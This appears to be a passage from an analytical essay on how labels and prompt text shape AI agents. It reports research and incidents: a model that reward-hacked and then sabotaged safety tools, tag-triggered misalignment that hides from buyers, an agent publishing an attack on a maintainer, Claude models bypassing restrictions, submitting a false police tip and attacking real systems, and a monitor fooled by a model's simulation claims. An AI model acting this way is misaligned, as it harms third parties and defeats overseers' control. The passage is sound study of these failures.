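Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models that describes how they should behave and which aims should take priority when they conflict. Anthropic uses it to produce and rank training examples, so any effect it has ends up in the weights, and editing the published text would not immediately change Claude's behavior. The "constitutions" in the superego agent are prompt text, so an edit to one takes effect on the next call.

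A sentence in a training document also doesn't fix a model's behavior the way a setting would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) quotes a line from Claude's constitution under which Claude should behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Anthropic then audited Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge model linked a concrete choice by Mythos to signs that it was treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic doesn't report whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. The figures also don't measure the effect of the constitution's line, which would require comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it.

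Researchers have made that kind of comparison for other training text. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text collections that portrayed AI differently. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about misbehaving AI raised it. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic similarly attributes an earlier Claude's blackmail threats during tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Anthropic was explaining behaviour it had already seen, whereas Tice and colleagues ran an experiment, though on much smaller models. If both are right, some of a model's values come from novelists and forum users who did not intend to shape them.

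Run-time text is much easier to test. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has a file called SOUL.md that describes the agent's character and limits. The scaffold copies this file into the prompt. The user or the agent can rewrite it in a minute, although people tend to think of a soul as the part of someone that can't be swapped.

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib who had rejected the agent's code. The agent's operator later released its SOUL.md file, which included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. That instruction is an obvious possible cause of the attack, but confirming this would require rerunning the agent with and without it.

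Anthropic did run such a comparison on a more mundane question, how a model handles duplicated code. Willison (2026) quotes its guide to prompting Claude Fable 5.2, which suggests telling the model "You are the owner and long-term maintainer of this codebase". On small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code into one shared function in about 75% of runs with this sentence, which doesn't mention duplication, and in under 10% of runs without it.

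McDermott's renaming test is more complicated to apply to language-model agents. Renaming a Lisp function from UNDERSTAND to G0034 did not change the program's behaviour, because the computer made no use of the word's meaning. In a language-model agent, the label is often part of the prompt, and a model told that it is a critic may write different things from one told that it is "model call B". An engineer can first rename the part on the diagram, which changes only what people expect, and then rename it in the prompt. If the agent catches fewer errors after the second change, the word "critic" was helping it catch them.

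### A direction called "evil"

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for character traits inside two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The main traits were evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. They found a vector for each trait like this:

1. Another model writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be malicious and to be kind, along with a set of questions.
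2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model scores each answer for the trait.
3. The researchers record the internal activity at each layer during the answers and calculate

v = (mean activity in answers that show the trait) − (mean activity in answers that don't)

As with Kim and colleagues' surprise feature, pushing the activity along v strengthens the trait and pushing it the other way weakens it. The vector also works as a measure of the trait. The activity's position along v just before the model started to answer correlated with how strongly the answer showed the trait (0.75 to 0.83). After further training, the shift along v correlated with the change in behaviour (0.76 to 0.97).

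The label "evil" passes part of McDermott's test, because adding the vector to the model still raises the judge's scores if the vector is renamed v17. But engineers can remove a real module without damaging the rest of the system, and this vector couldn't be removed quite so cleanly. When Runjin Chen and colleagues subtracted it from a model that had picked up a bad trait in training, the trait faded, but the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU could also fall.

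Adding the vector during training worked better. The vector already supplied the bad trait, so moving the weights in that direction did less to improve the model's fit to the training data. After the researchers removed the vector, the model showed less of the trait and kept more of its general ability.

### Bad code, bad answers

They also found that training on wrong answers to mathematics problems could raise a model's score for evil. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues had already reported a more dramatic case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security hole and no warning. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including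 that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

In the control experiments, neither training on secure code nor training on the same insecure code had this effect when the user's request explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same insecure programs with or without that explanation, so the effect depended on whether the code harmed the person who had asked for it.

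In another version, the bad code appeared in training only when the prompt contained a particular tag. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the tag was present and hardly any when it wasn't. A buyer who tested the model without knowing the tag would have found very little wrong with it.

Training for ordinary work can have a similar effect. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, in which a model trained on real coding environments learned to cheat by getting programs past the tests without solving the problems. It went on to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do either. Anthropic then told the model, in a line added to the training prompts, that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

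In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) identified an internal feature of GPT-4o that looks a little more like a module. It is active on text in the voice of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model's good behaviour.

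On balance, these experiments undermine the idea of a separate value module. If a model stored its values separately, training it on code would not have changed its views on enslaving people. A weaker idea survives, which is that much of the change occurs along a few directions that researchers can measure and adjust. Developers can use these directions to influence the model's values, but they are part of the same internal activity that produces the rest of the model's behavior.

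This affects what the shop should test after a change. Suppose it trains its model on old cases in which clerks stalled customers to save money. Besides the obvious check for whether the agent now stalls refunds, the shop should check how it treats people who only want to know the opening hours.

### Which agent, and at which step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error, which is very nearly the point of failure, as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human annotators marked the agent and step responsible for each failure.

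They then tested whether language models could find the same answers. One method gave the model the whole log, another went through it step by step, and a third repeatedly cut the log in half and had the model choose the half with the mistake. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

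A more promising method is to have the model simulate the rerun. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., 2025) prompts it to infer a hidden cause, propose a corrected action, and predict what would have followed. This found the faulty step 47% of the time on Who&When's automatically designed systems, compared with 17% for the baseline, and 29% of the time on hand-designed systems, compared with 12%. Today's models are much better and would probably score higher.

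But the answer key is also partly guesswork. The annotators judged from the logs which correction would have made the task succeed, and they were often unsure. An engineer with the running system can make the correction and see whether the task succeeds.

A log also limits which mistakes an investigator can find. The refund agent's log for March contains call A, call B and the payment of £900. An investigator would choose among those three and probably blame call B. The actual mistake was that nobody deleted a line in January, and the log has no entry for that omission.

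In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures by kind instead. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds in three groups. A little over 40% of the failures came from the design of the system and its instructions, about a third from breakdowns between agents, such as one ignoring what another had written, and the rest from failures of checking. Human experts who applied the taxonomy independently agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

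Some of their examples come from ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents have job titles. In one run, the chief product officer agent acted as chief executive and ended a discussion on its own authority. In another, a verifier approved a chess program after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess. In both cases, the job title suggested a limit or check that the code didn't enforce.

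Cemri and colleagues then changed ChatDev while keeping the same model. Clearer role descriptions that gave the senior agent the last word raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of the program against the original task raised it by 15.6%. These results are better evidence than the taxonomy itself, because a failure that readers classify as "checking" may have started much earlier, as the March refund did.

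### What was supposed to stop the action

The same questions apply when an agent takes an unintended action on a real website. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) sorts such actions by Claude into four groups. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own fetch tool. Anthropic found little real-world harm.

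Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in and submitted the tip form. The tip went to the site's spam records and never reached a detective.

Apparently only the model's own judgement could stop it from pressing the submit button in that task. By the definition of a point of failure, though, the problem began with whoever let a model practise on live pages it could write to. With the link shorteners, the scaffold did have a limit, but the model found a route that the limit didn't cover, much as a customer might find the refund agent's gift cards.

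Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Designers usually want persistence in an agent, and Rao and Georgeff's formula for it includes a condition for giving up. Anthropic applied its remedies in three places.

| Remedy | Where it applies | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| No live web access in internal evaluations | The environment | The model's tendency to work around limits, wherever it still has access |
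| A classifier that blocks a flagged action, ends the task and alerts a person | The scaffold | Actions that the classifier fails to flag |
| Modified training | The weights | Situations unlike any in the training |

The web access remedy is the bluntest and most certain, and Southern's (2026) *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* also reports it. Anthropic introduced the classifier after some earlier incidents. It functions as a governor, though it isn't called one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that it works before the tool call runs. It checks for a model trying to escape its testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access.

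### Editing the evidence and running it again

Those earlier incidents were more serious, and Anthropic investigated them in more depth. In four cases, one in January 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which makes the configuration the point of failure.

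That answer is correct but tells nobody what the models would do next time. To find out, Anthropic restarted them from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence in front of them:

- Claude Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
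- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- An internal research model had stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck.

Someone who read only the transcripts would have got at least two of these wrong. In July, Anthropic announced that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Part of the evidence came from another small experiment, in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the surrounding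 context. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system.

One kind of monitor reads a model's intermediate text after the event and checks it for sabotage or recklessness. When Anthropic tried it on the old transcripts, it caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, where the model's repeated statements about a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no one was being harmed. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. So the shop's Critic may do worse if it reads the Planner's justification for a refund than if it gets only the order record and the amount.

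Anthropic also searched its training for a cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one, but adding more training environments aimed at good behaviour reduced the bias on a separate test. Van Duijn and colleagues ask whether the right unit of analysis for an agent is the model, the system or the environment, and in these incidents Anthropic found something to fix in all three.

### When the agent guesses what the test is for

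These reruns assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, always after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what this predicts for a real environment.

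*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in long safety evaluations, where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

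They then changed the prompt. Telling an agent that someone was evaluating it made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false.

"Evaluation awareness" is also a mental label, and this experiment shows that it covers two different things. Guessing the examiner's purpose changed behaviour far more than merely recognising a test, which had little effect by itself. A shop that tests its refund agent on invented cases should therefore make them look like ordinary customer messages. If a case looks like a fraud test, the agent may refuse an honest customer's refund, and the shop could "correct" a fault that never occurs in real use.

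### Low risk without a safeguard

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out a chain of claims for why misalignment was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. One is that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do something harmful without anyone noticing. Others concern how likely unknown misalignment is and whether monitoring and blocking would limit the damage.

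Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions.

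A missing ability can keep a system safe for a while, but unlike a component, it can't be inspected or installed in the next version. The governor still checks every payment after the shop replaces its model, but if the agent has been harmless only because its model never worked out how to issue gift cards, a better model may remove that protection immediately. The October incidents suggest that this already matters, since several of them took some ingenuity.

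### What a name does to the people who use it

Researchers can test whether names change what people expect without examining a model's internals. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe, Ranjay Krishna and colleagues had 260 people work with a conversational agent and varied only the metaphor that introduced it, such as a toddler or an experienced professional. Human operators, who didn't know which metaphor each participant had seen, secretly played the agent. After using it, people rated the agent higher when the metaphor had suggested low competence. People therefore judged the same performance against the standard the metaphor had set. In another of their studies, metaphors of high competence made people more willing to try the system.

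Plainer descriptions can also affect how people judge a system. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) found that calling the same decision-making systems "algorithms", "artificial intelligence", "computer programs" or other terms affected how complex people thought they were and how much they trusted them. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who expected it to care rated it as more trustworthy and more effective. The effect was stronger among participants who talked to a language model than among those who talked to a simple rule-based program.

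In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue that interfaces make models seem human without any explicit label, through chat layouts, turn-taking and artificial "thinking" delays. They want designers to try metaphors that make the differences between people and models visible. For example, an animation during the wait could show some of what the model is doing. The paper doesn't test this proposal, so it can't show that such an animation would improve anyone's judgement. The trust study on intermediate text gives some reason to doubt that it would, because R1's full reasoning did little to stop people from accepting wrong answers.

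None of these experiments tested designers, who know what the code does and might not be misled by the words. A simple experiment could check this. Two groups of engineers would get the refund agent, its log and the mistaken £900 payment. One group's diagram would label the parts Planner, Memory and Critic, while the other's would label them model call A, text file and model call B. The experimenter would record what each engineer changed first and how long they took to delete the line about 60 days. If the first group spent more of its time rewriting the Critic's prompt than the second spent on the same prompt, that would be some direct evidence for Mitchell's claim that these words mislead experts too.
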